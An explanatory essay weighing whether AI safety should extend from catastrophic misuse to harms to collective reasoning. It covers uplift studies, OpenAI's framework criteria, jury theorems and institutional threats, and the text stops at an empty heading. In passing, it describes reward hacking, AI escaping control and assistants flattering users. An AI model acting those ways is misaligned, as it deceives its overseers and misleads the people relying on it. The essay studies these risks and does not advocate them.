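# Should AI safety research extend beyond catastrophic misuse to harms to collective reasoning?

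## AI safety and its focus on catastrophic misuse

AI safety is research and practice aimed at preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People in the field study how these systems fail, test what new models can do before companies release them, and build defences against faults and abuse. They work in AI companies, universities, non-profit organisations and government institutes, and disagree about which harms the field covers. Much of their effort goes into enormous or plainly criminal harms, such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks, sexual images of children and violence against particular people. Some researchers think that AI also damages how groups reason, what the public knows and how democracies deliberate, and that AI safety should address this slower harm, which is spread over many people. Whether they are right depends partly on why the field focuses on enormous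 or criminal harms.

An AI system can cause harm in three ways. In misuse, a person deliberately uses a working system to cause harm, as when someone asks a chatbot for help with a nerve agent. In misalignment, the system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. In an accident, the system causes harm by mistake, as when it misreads a scan or invents a drug dose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, covers malicious use under one heading and malfunctions, which include both unreliable systems and loss of human control, under another. A third heading, systemic risks, includes effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

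Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass death or comparable damage. Bright-line misuse is the use of AI for acts that almost everyone agrees should be forbidden at any scale, such as making child sexual abuse material or planning an attack on a person. Using AI for a biological attack is both, but most bright-line misuse is far from catastrophic.

### How extreme harm came to the centre

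*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who speculated about machines far more intelligent than people. Bostrom argued that because the outcomes could range from benevolent to catastrophic, alignment research has to come before such machines are built. Yudkowsky argued that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and drive humanity extinct. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good, took up this concern and made reducing the risk of extinction a long-term moral priority.

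In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, gave the subject an engineering agenda of five problems: avoiding side effects that a system's goal doesn't account for; preventing reward hacking, where a system collects its reward without doing the job; overseeing work that people cannot check piece by piece; learning by trial and error without disastrous errors; and coping with conditions unlike those of training. All five could arise in a household robot, and none requires a catastrophe, though Roytburg and Miller connect several of them to the older fears.

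Research on AI's everyday harms developed separately, under the name of AI ethics. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, trace its start to systems already in use, such as face-analysis software with unequal error rates and a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. AI ethics researchers founded their own conferences, studied bias, privacy and misinformation, and looked for causes in data and institutions as much as in the model. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, observe that people in AI safety often treat those three topics as marginal or as someone else's responsibility, even though many of them would probably accept a definition of their field that includes all three.

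Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 AI safety and AI ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields. Critics of AI safety object that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI harms now, while AI ethics is criticized for calls for justice or inclusion that are hard to turn into anything an engineer can build.

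Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that AI safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking AI ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, against 78% of the ethics papers. Some of this gap comes from the definitions they gave the model, which put discrimination, privacy loss and similar harms under ethics, and misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk under safety.

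AI companies began to formalize their work on catastrophic misuse in late 2023, when they started publishing safety frameworks. These policies state which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what safeguards those capabilities trigger. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones, and more than a dozen companies now have one. OpenAI (2023) began the trial version of its Preparedness Framework by saying that the scientific study of catastrophic risk "has fallen far short of where we need to be". The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, lists three dangers on which consensus is forming: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems that act against human intentions or rapidly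 improve themselves. Every member's framework covers at least two of them.

### Three senses of scope

The claim that AI safety should cover a further kind of harm can mean three things, which are easy to confuse. It can mean that the harm counts as an AI safety problem, that research on it should get money and effort, or that it should be a possible reason to withhold a model from release.

What counts as AI safety research, what gets funded, and what can delay a product are separate questions, and an argument for a broader answer to one need not apply to the others. Suppose a team studies whether chatbots narrow the range of political opinion in a country. A funder could consider this AI safety research and still give nearly every available grant to biosecurity, because they think an engineered pandemic would be far worse. A company could fund the team generously but refuse to delay a product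 over its results, because nobody has a test for narrowed opinion with a defensible pass mark. A company may also hold back a product over copyright or data-protection law without anyone considering copyright a branch of AI safety.

Setting conditions for releasing a model requires a stronger argument than starting a research programme, which can begin with a hunch. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that company frameworks share a commitment to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards for it are ready. To apply that commitment, a company needs a capability it can test for, a threshold for how much is too much, and someone with the authority to stop the work.

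OpenAI's framework separates research priorities from release decisions. It has Tracked Categories, whose thresholds can stop a release, and Research Categories, which cover abilities that might contribute to severe harm but that the company cannot yet define well enough to track. For Research Categories, OpenAI promises to develop threat models and ways to measure the risk. An advocate of work on public reasoning could ask for the same commitment without asking for thresholds that can stop a release.

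A change in one sense of "AI safety" will tend to affect the others. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the boundary of a discipline shapes what its members read, whom they work with and which experts officials consult, so a wider definition would probably shift some funding. Silva and Oduro see release conditions as influencing research in turn, because frameworks determine which tests get built, and those tests shape which work can get funded and published.

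### How misuse safeguards work

Companies that guard a model against catastrophic misuse follow roughly the same procedure, which starts with identifying who might misuse the model and what they might do. The Frontier Model Forum calls this step threat modelling, a term from computer security. Analysts may start with a disaster, such as the release of a pathogen, and work back to what a model would have to contribute, or start with something a model can do and work forward to who might exploit it. Either way, they aim for fairly specific scenarios, such as a person of low or moderate skill making a known chemical weapon with a model's help, or a highly skilled group using a model to design a new biological weapon.

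The next step is to measure uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to what a person could already do without it. For example, a model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) explains why biology gets special attention. Governments can control nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, but the starting materials for a biological weapon occur in nature, so the skill to work with them is one of the main barriers left, and a model that can supply that skill lowers the barrier.

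Experiments have produced mixed results on whether AI helps novices with biology that could be misused. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which people with little or no experience of complex biology spent up to 13 hours on computer-based tasks. Access to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, substantially improved their results, and they outscored experts on several tests. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices were not using the models' full capabilities.

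*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI models help novices with laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together imitate the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models tended to get further through the intermediate steps. A pooled estimate put their success on a typical task at 1.4 times that of the others, but the range of 0.74 to 2.62 is consistent with either a real benefit or none.

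The trial offers little reassurance about the stronger models that have since replaced those of mid-2025. It does show that a high score on a biology test is a poor measure of whether a model can make a novice dangerous in the lab. Uplift is hard to measure even for the form of misuse that researchers have studied most closely, which weakens the case for dismissing a different harm because nobody can measure it well.

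After estimating uplift, a company sets a threshold. It could in principle base the threshold on risk or on the computing power used to train the model. Most companies use capabilities instead because, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) explains, capabilities are easier to measure than risk and track it better than computing power does. For example, a model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. It reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could run the whole process of making one without human intervention.

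With a fixed baseline such as 2021, everyone knows the standard, but a careful company may fall behind careless rivals. A moving baseline counts only what a model adds to what is already on the market. The Frontier Model Forum warns that risk can then rise gradually, as each release looks harmless compared with the last.

When a model crosses a threshold, its developer applies safeguards, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes in general terms. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, and run classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers and block or flag harmful ones. They can also monitor how people use the model, step in when something looks wrong, and reserve the most sensitive abilities for users whose identity they have checked. Each of these safeguards is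 imperfect. For example, a filter that removed everything useful to a weapon-maker would also remove much of what a vaccine researcher needs, and a user can sometimes restore the missing knowledge by pasting it into the conversation. Companies therefore combine several safeguards, attack their own defences to find the gaps, and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes the recommendation and the company's leadership decides.

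### OpenAI's five criteria

Few dangers get this treatment, and OpenAI has published an unusually explicit test for choosing them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, dated 15 April 2025, makes a capability a Tracked Category only if the risk meets five criteria:

- *Plausible.* One can identify a causal path by which the capability leads to severe harm.
- *Measurable.* OpenAI can build or adopt tests of the capability that closely track the potential for that harm.
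- *Severe.* There is a plausible scenario in which the harm reaches the framework's bar for severity.
- *Net new.* Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of actor or for that cost, using the tools available in about 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable.* People feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

A footnote in OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. For comparison, the British government's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. OpenAI adds in the footnote that its other safety work addresses many harms below its threshold, and that it set the threshold high to give the worst risks proportionate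 attention. OpenAI may therefore still work on a lesser harm, but this framework won't lead it to hold back a model because of one.

Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. The 2023 version of the framework also tracked persuasion, but *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that OpenAI had moved it elsewhere. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological weapons among its Research Categories instead, even though a nuclear explosion would clearly be severe. Among the reasons its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) cites are the great physical obstacles to building a bomb, such as obtaining fissile material, and the impossibility of fully studying nuclear weapons development outside classified settings. A capability must meet all the criteria, so OpenAI can exclude a harm of any size because it cannot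 test for it. The Frontier Model Forum has a very similar list for the industry as a whole, which covers added risk, severity, credibility, and speed or irreversibility, but not measurability.

Later documents have not changed the five criteria. The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a much lower threshold, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but OpenAI wrote it to comply with Californian and European rules. On publishing it, OpenAI (2026) stated that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for the most serious risks. In August 2026, after early evidence that a coming model named Astra might cross the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. It was still applying the existing thresholds in September, when it announced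 in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed the Critical threshold. No third version of the framework appears to have come out by early December 2026.

### Three cases

A biological weapon meets all five criteria, though less clearly than one might expect. The path from a model's advice to the release of a pathogen is easy to describe. Tests exist, though they have the weakness that Hong and colleagues exposed. An attack could kill thousands, and OpenAI puts the possible toll from a new agent of the most dangerous class in the millions. Nobody can take back a contagious pathogen once it is released. Net newness is the criterion most open to argument, because five people in the laboratory trial completed the core tasks using only the internet. However, they had a fully equipped laboratory, and the virus they were producing was not a weapon. The criterion also depends on scale, actor and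 cost, and it would be new for many more people to have the ability at far less expense.

Child sexual abuse material gives a different result. The path is plausible, since image generators can produce such pictures. A company can test whether its model does so, although a test that elicits the prohibited material also creates it. The material is much older than generative AI, but a model can produce it in any quantity at almost no cost, and both changes count under the net-new criterion. Once copies circulate, nobody can recover them all. The case fails on severity because, however grave the wrong to each child, no single image or offender kills or gravely injures thousands of people.

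OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not expressly exclude adding up the victims of all the images over many years. But such a sum fits the five criteria badly, because they are worded for a single outcome, caused by a particular actor and occurring at a particular moment. The 2026 legal framework is stricter still and counts only losses "arising from a single incident".

Under the framework, the risk that a model could help someone attack one person is nowhere near a reason to delay it, because such an attack fails two of the criteria. If a man asked a chatbot to help him work out his former partner's daily movements so that he could kill her, the path to harm would be plausible and her death would be irremediable. But the threshold is thousands of deaths, and people were planning such murders without AI long before 2021.

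Yet the murder and the images are bright-line cases, and hardly anyone thinks a model should help with either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AI-generated content and criminal activity first under malicious use, before cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The scale of harm alone therefore cannot explain the present focus. Both small cases involve an identifiable act, perpetrator and victim. The law on both is settled, and people who disagree about nearly everything else agree that they are wrong.

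Those features also suit the tools developers use to prevent misuse. A developer can train a model to refuse a request only if the request is recognisably bad, and a classifier needs clear examples of what to block. Agreement also matters politically, since a company that refuses to help with murder does not have to defend itself against charges of taking sides. The Frontier Model Forum observes that countries generally acknowledge catastrophic risks and that international law sometimes covers them already. It adds that this is not necessarily true of other AI risks, where culture may shape how people see the danger.

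Misalignment and discrimination also test this explanation. Misalignment has no human offender and no settled law, but companies include it because of the scale of the possible harm. They track AI self-improvement because they fear losing control of the result. Discrimination is harder to explain. Many countries outlaw it and its victims are real, but Silva and Oduro find that most company frameworks contain no trigger for it. They blame the field's idea of whose suffering counts as catastrophe and whose as mere bias, and they may be right about the history. A more mundane obstacle is that a model that treats Black applicants worse may never produce a single answer that a filter could catch, because the wrong appears only when someone compares thousands of answers. Damage to public reasoning is hard to detect for the same reason, and people who agree that discrimination is wrong may still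 disagree about whether a given change in public opinion is damage.

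## What collective epistemics means

Collective epistemics is how well a group or society gathers evidence, forms beliefs, corrects its errors and makes decisions on that basis. Epistemic harm is damage to a person's or group's ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well. Calling a change in public opinion an epistemic harm therefore requires a standard for how well the public reasons. Both terms come from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief.

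For most of its history, epistemology focused on individual thinkers. René Descartes thought one's own reasoning was the most promising route to truth, and John Locke denied that opinions borrowed from others were knowledge. Social epistemology, a fairly recent correction to this focus, studies how people can best pursue the truth with the help of, or in the face of, others, and how groups can do so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*.

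According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999) applied two values of classical epistemology, possessing truths and avoiding errors, to social matters such as law, science and democracy. On this approach, a practice is good if it leaves people with more true beliefs and fewer false ones. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) focuses instead on the processes by which a society produces, distributes and assesses reliable information. It defines a society as epistemically secure if it can reliably avert threats to those processes.

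These standards can lead to different conclusions about the same society. The citizens of a country with an honest government may believe many true things but have no way to notice if the government began to lie. They would do well by Goldman's standard and badly on epistemic security. Recent definitions are meant to cover both. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) addresses both humanity's collective capacity for accurate belief and good reasoning and the health of the information environment.

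### Group reasoning, public knowledge and deliberation

Collective epistemics has three parts. The first is group reasoning, in which a definite set of people, such as a jury or a research team, reaches a joint judgment. The group may know something that most of its members do not. On a large ship, for instance, several sailors each take a bearing, and a plotter combines the bearings to find the ship's position, which can't be determined from a single bearing.

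Public knowledge is what a whole population knows or could readily find out. It depends on trust, because nobody has time to master every subject. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that people rely on the testimony of scientists, journalists and other experts, and increasingly get it through AI systems. Public knowledge also depends on institutions that need funding. Zuckerman (2026) reports in *Civic Information Architecture* that the move from search engines to AI is worsening journalism's financial troubles.

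Democratic deliberation is the exchange of reasons among citizens before they decide something together. Deliberative democrats hold that this exchange is essential to the legitimacy of a democratic decision. Peter (2016) explains in *The Epistemology of Deliberative Democracy* that earlier versions of the theory, including that of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, took deliberation to aim at consensus, while contemporary versions accept that people may still disagree and have to vote.

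Epistemic democrats also ask whether democratic procedures tend to reach good decisions, judged by a standard independent of the procedures themselves. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Democratic reason* that they do, because inclusive deliberation and majority rule make the many more likely to be right than the few. Jack Knight, who joined Landemore and colleagues in *Roundtable on Epistemic Democracy and its Critics* (2016), shares much of this view but thinks its supporters pay too little attention to the conditions under which it holds, such as limits on inequalities of power.

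Suppose a country's citizens stopped arguing about policy, asked a very accurate machine how to vote, and got better laws. Someone who valued democracy only for its results would have no complaint. A deliberative democrat would object that the laws no longer rested on reasons the citizens had given one another. Landemore sees no contradiction in valuing democracy for both its results and its deliberation, and anyone who does can count the loss of deliberation as a harm even when decisions improve.

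### Why a group can reason better or worse than its members

A group can benefit from having members who search in different places. Lu Hong and Scott Page modelled a problem as a ring of locations, each with a score. Each agent could look a few fixed distances ahead, say 3, 7 and 10 places, and kept moving to the best location it could see until it could do no better. Groups of randomly chosen agents tended to beat groups of the best individual performers, because the best performers searched in similar ways and so added little to one another's efforts. Critics doubt that such a simple model can support a general claim about diversity. A community can also benefit from its members' stubbornness. A scientist who tests only a favourite theory reasons badly as an individual, but if the scientists in a community each have a different favourite, all the theories get tested.

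A group can also reason worse than any of its members. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires both that the defendant had a duty not to do something and that the defendant did it. One judge accepts both points and finds the defendant liable. The second accepts only the duty and the third accepts only the act, so both find the defendant not liable. If the court decides both points and the verdict by majority vote, it contradicts itself even though each judge is consistent, because it concludes that the defendant had the duty and broke it but is not liable.

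Copying causes a different kind of failure. Suppose that nearly everyone in a group has private information that Nissan shares are a better buy than General Motors shares. The first buyer is one of the few whose information favours General Motors, and buys General Motors shares. The next buyer sees this, sets aside their own information and does the same, as do later buyers as the purchases add up. Economists call this an information cascade. Each person has responded sensibly to what others did, but most of the group's information had no effect on what people bought.

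The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled communities whose members try competing options and share their results. He found that densely connected communities can be less likely to settle on the better option, because a misleading early result reaches everyone at once and they all give up on that option before anyone has tested it enough. *Towards a Critical Social Epistemology of Social Media* describes a related conflict on social media, where dense connections can benefit individual users while causing trouble for the institution. So one cannot judge a tool's effect on a public by adding up its effects on individual users.

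### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved the best-known result about group judgment in 1785. A group votes by majority between two options, one of which is correct. The number of voters, n, is odd, and each voter has the same probability p of being right. If the voters are independent, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

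Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. Each term is the chance that exactly k voters are right, and the sum covers every k that makes a majority. Condorcet showed that if p is more than one half, P rises towards 1 as the group grows. The votes behave like tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth, and with enough tosses the favoured side almost surely comes up more often.

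Voters are independent if learning whether one is right doesn't help you predict whether another is. A secret ballot doesn't guarantee this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, votes that don't influence each other may still have common causes, such as the same witness report, the same concepts, or a hot and noisy room. When a common cause misleads one voter, it probably misleads others too.

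An AI assistant that many people consult is also a common cause of their answers. Suppose 101 people judge independently, and each is right 60% of the time. Some of them then adopt the answer of a single assistant that is right 90% of the time, while the others keep judging for themselves.

| People copying the assistant | Average individual accuracy | Chance that the majority is right | Assistant accuracy needed to avoid a loss |
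|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 97.9% | not applicable |
| 21 | 66.2% | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| 41 | 72.2% | 90.0% | 97.9% |

If 21 people copy the assistant, all 21 vote correctly whenever it is right. The other 80 people then need to cast only 30 correct votes for the majority to be right, which they almost always do. When the assistant is wrong, they need to cast 51, which they do only about 29% of the time. The majority is therefore right with a probability of about 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.29, or 0.929. With 41 copiers, the other 60 people practically never cast the 51 correct votes needed when the assistant is wrong, so the majority is right almost exactly as often as the assistant.

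Consulting the assistant raises each copier's accuracy from 60% to 90%, yet the group makes more than three times as many mistakes as before. To avoid this loss, the assistant must be right about 97.1% of the time with 21 copiers, or 97.9% with 41. With 41 copiers, the assistant has in effect replaced the crowd, so it must be as reliable as the whole crowd was when its members judged independently.

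The majority becomes less reliable because the copiers' mistakes are correlated. If the 21 people had separate advisers, each right 90% of the time and erring independently, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

A shared assistant can also help a lot when people know little. If each of the 101 people were right only 52% of the time, an independent majority would be right about 66% of the time. If 21 of them instead copied the same assistant, which is right 90% of the time, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. So the example shows only that shared assistants can be bad for a group that was doing well without them. Experiments on homogenization, a fall in the variety of ideas and arguments in a population, can test how much real users converge.

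### Objections to applying the theorem to real publics

Real voters were never independent. They watched the same television channels and read the same newspapers long before chatbots existed, so 97.9% is too high a baseline for any actual public. An assistant adds to the correlation that already existed between voters, but it might reduce the total if it replaced a single dominant broadcaster.

Theorists can partly repair the independence assumption by treating votes as independent once their common causes are fixed. But the theorem then requires every voter to be right more often than not whatever those causes are, even when the evidence is misleading, and no real voter meets that standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a weaker version, which assumes only that evidence favours the truth more often than it misleads. Larger groups are still more reliable under this assumption,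 but their accuracy levels off below certainty. Roughly, even an enormous group is only as good as the evidence its members share. A public of any size therefore inherits the errors of an AI system on which everyone relies.

The theorem also depends on voters' competence. If voters are right less than half the time, larger groups are less likely to reach the correct answer. For example, 101 independent people who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only about 2% of the time. Voters also differ in ability, so adding people can make a group less accurate. And in a very large electorate, where a single vote hardly matters, people may put less effort into forming a judgment.

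A more basic objection is that many political questions may have no correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* calls the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption behind such results. There is a correct answer to whether a dam will hold, but whether the money for it should have gone to schools depends partly on values, and some philosophers doubt that there are facts about those. In an election, it may be unclear whether voters are supposed to pick the candidate who would best promote the public good or the one who would best satisfy their preferences. At the roundtable with Knight and colleagues, Landemore replies to critics that, for empirical matters at least, one can check whether the chosen solution worked. The theorem could therefore still apply to much of politics, though not all of it.

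Discussion makes people's judgments more alike, but it also gives each person more information, and the gain in competence usually outweighs the loss of independence. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that people should stop talking to each other. An assistant could have the same effect as discussion if it brought people evidence they would otherwise have missed. The problem in the worked example comes from people who adopt an answer without adding anything of their own.

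### Epistemic harm and its neighbours

Epistemic harm to a group is a loss of ability. Misinformation, one of several things that often accompany it, is a property of content. GFMD's *Epistemic security*, a web page on supporting the media, makes this distinction between the quality of content and the stability of the system through which societies know things. A false story does little to that system if newspapers correct it within a day and readers then stop believing it. Accurate content can also do serious damage. For example, a tobacco company may publicize only the genuine, independent studies that happened to find no link between smoking and cancer. Models described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show how a propagandist who shares such a biased sample of real results can mislead policy makers.

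Deceiving one person wrongs that person but usually does not change how the group reasons. If a fraudster convinces a pensioner that he is calling from her bank, she has a false belief and may lose her money. The group's reasoning is harmed only if such calls become so common that nobody can rely on a voice over the telephone, because the public then loses a way of getting evidence.

Polarization is the division of opinion into opposed camps. It need not be an epistemic harm, since two camps may disagree about how heavily to tax the rich while understanding the evidence equally well. The harmful kind appears in network models where people put less trust in evidence from those who disagree with them. The camps become stable, and each ignores what the other finds out. Detecting this would require checking whether evidence still passes between the camps, not just how far apart their opinions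 are.

Disagreement is often useful. In Zollman's models, a community needs it for a while because members who disagree keep testing options the others have given up. A fall in disagreement may mean people have found the truth, or that they have all started asking the same source.

### Four hard cases

One of Seger and colleagues' main themes is that abundant information spreads people's attention thin, so essential information may not reach everyone who needs it. If AI systems filled every news feed with accurate but trivial reports, such as what celebrities had for lunch, and people missed essential information as a result, that would be an epistemic harm by the definition used here, even though every report was true. Researchers could measure how many residents learn of an evacuation order within an hour, or how long officials take to find the serious objections in a public consultation,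 which language models can now swamp with submissions. They would also need figures from before AI systems filled the feeds, because the same technologies have given citizens more access to information than ever before.

A false belief can also spread by honest argument. Suppose early trials of two drugs favour the worse one, and after a fair debate all doctors adopt it. Patients suffer, but nobody's ability to reason has declined, so the definition does not count this as epistemic harm. If it did, every mistake would qualify, and people could accuse their opponents of damaging public reasoning for winning an argument they should have lost. It would be epistemic harm if the new consensus stopped people from testing the rejected drug. One could therefore measure how many researchers still work on the alternative and how quickly opinion changes when better evidence arrives.

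The hardest case is a public that becomes more accurate but less able to check what it believes. The same puzzle appears in Plato's *Meno*, where, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts, the question is whether travellers need a guide who knows the way or only one with a true belief about it. Both guides would ordinarily reach the destination, but if someone moved the signposts, only a guide who understands the route would be likely to notice.

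*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) argues on economic grounds that the accuracy itself may not last. In its model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. An investor, for example, needs to know how bonds work and how soon they will need the money. People who make an effort to learn acquire both kinds, and some of what they learn adds to the community's general knowledge. An AI system that gives accurate personal advice makes that effort less worthwhile. Each person is better off relying on the advice, but nobody takes into account that they have stopped contributing to general knowledge.

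If people readily cut back their effort to learn and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge in the model eventually vanishes, although the personal advice remains good. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse. Welfare in the model is highest when the advice is less than perfectly accurate, and they consider deliberately making the advice less accurate to preserve people's reasons to learn. Better ways of pooling what people discover always raise welfare in the model.

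This is a theory, and its conclusion depends on how much new knowledge still has to come from people. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI systems that generate knowledge by themselves. In that case, some general knowledge survives the collapse, and the rest of the argument holds as long as what these systems contribute is not a perfect substitute for human effort. That condition is less likely to hold as AI gets better at research.

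People have never checked most of what they believe. Few patients could test a drug, but medicine works because independent researchers can. An individual's inability to check a claim therefore doesn't harm the group if enough other people can check it and the public would listen to them. The group is harmed when those people disappear or come to rely on the same AI system. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes how a single unchecked belief can support many others: someone who lets an AI system decide which news sources are reliable may then accept whatever those sources report. To measure how much of the ability to check has been lost, researchers could plant errors in an assistant's answers and count how many users catch, or take the assistant away and test what users can still work out. They could also count how many laboratories or newsrooms can verify an important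 claim without it.

Finally, distrust may be justified. Suppose a health ministry has repeatedly hidden bad results, and the public stops believing its announcements. A survey would record a fall in trust, but people have corrected an error about whom to believe. The ministry did the harm when it hid the results. How closely trust follows reliability is a better measure than the level of trust. Researchers could rank sources by their past accuracy and by how much people say they trust them, then compare the rankings.

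People find it hard to match their trust to a source's reliability. They often cannot judge a technical argument or an expert's credentials, and agreement among many experts may add little evidence if the same teacher trained them all. Someone who checks one chatbot's answer against another's faces a similar problem if both were trained on much the same text. Distrust becomes an epistemic harm when it extends to reliable sources, as when people who have seen many fake videos begin to dismiss genuine ones.

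## Diffuse harm: damage without a harmful output

Diffuse harm arises from many acts or outputs together, none of which is clearly harmful alone. As fake videos multiply, for example, people begin to doubt genuine ones, though no single fake would cause that doubt. A company could at least forbid each fake, but diffuse harm can also occur when every answer a model gives is accurate, polite and within the rules, which leaves nothing to forbid.

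### Accidents, misuse and structure

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) offer an early argument that AI poses risks beyond misuse and accidents. They object that both categories cover only the last step before the harm, when a person abuses the system or the system does something unintended, so policy aims to deter the person or fix the system. They want analysts to look further back, at how a technology changes the situation in which people act. Structural risk is the danger that such a change will push even competent, well-meaning people towards harmful or risky choices.

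One of their examples is the First World War. European railways ran on interlocking timetables, so governments had to mobilize their armies quickly and completely or not at all. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them, but on one prominent interpretation, this constraint helped cause the war and widen it. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

A risk is structural if the danger would have been about as great even if one person had behaved differently. By contrast, a more careful engineer might have prevented an accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

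Accidents can have structural causes too. The Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to stop, although commentators blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

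A structural risk may end in a sudden event, such as a war, whereas a diffuse harm need not. Both make it hard to find someone to blame. In an online discussion, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says that "structural" suggests no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. By contrast, people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

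### Institutions as a loop

*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI can damage democratic institutions even if each model behaves well. It treats an institution as a loop with three stages. Citizens send the institution votes, comments, petitions and lawsuits (input), officials, legislators or judges weigh these and decide (processing), and the institution explains its decisions in a form that people can understand, contest and use the next time they take part (feedback). Each stage may appear to work while the loop fails. For example, a ministry could receive thousands of letters and publish clear decisions that no longer have anything to do with what citizens want.

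The February 2026 draft listed six threats, and the March draft, *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, added power concentration. The March draft describes the threats in detail and discusses how each relates to alignment, the work of making models pursue the aims that people intend. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position: Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, went back to the original title.

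| Threat | What goes wrong | Relation to alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenization | Many people rely on similar models, and public debate loses ways of framing a problem | Current methods contribute to it |
| Belief reinforcement | Personalized assistants harden the views that users already hold | Current methods contribute to it, but less flattery would help |
| Congested bureaucracy | Officials receive more submissions than they can read | Better alignment would not prevent it |
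| Epistemic flood | Plausible content becomes much cheaper to produce than to check | Better alignment would help only a little |
| Unauditable authority | Citizens and regulators cannot reconstruct how an AI-assisted decision came about | More faithful explanations would help in part |
| Normative centralization | Governments that buy AI models import the developers' values | Current methods contribute to it |
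| Power concentration | Institutions depend less on citizens and more on AI providers | Better alignment would not prevent it |

The February draft assumed well-aligned models and held that all these risks would remain even if the alignment problem were solved. The March draft claims less, since it accepts that better alignment would reduce some of them. That makes the argument more credible, but some threats are still better supported by evidence than others. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that all seven are already visible to some degree, yet part of their evidence for power concentration comes from military systems that they describe as largely still in development.

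### A flooded comment system

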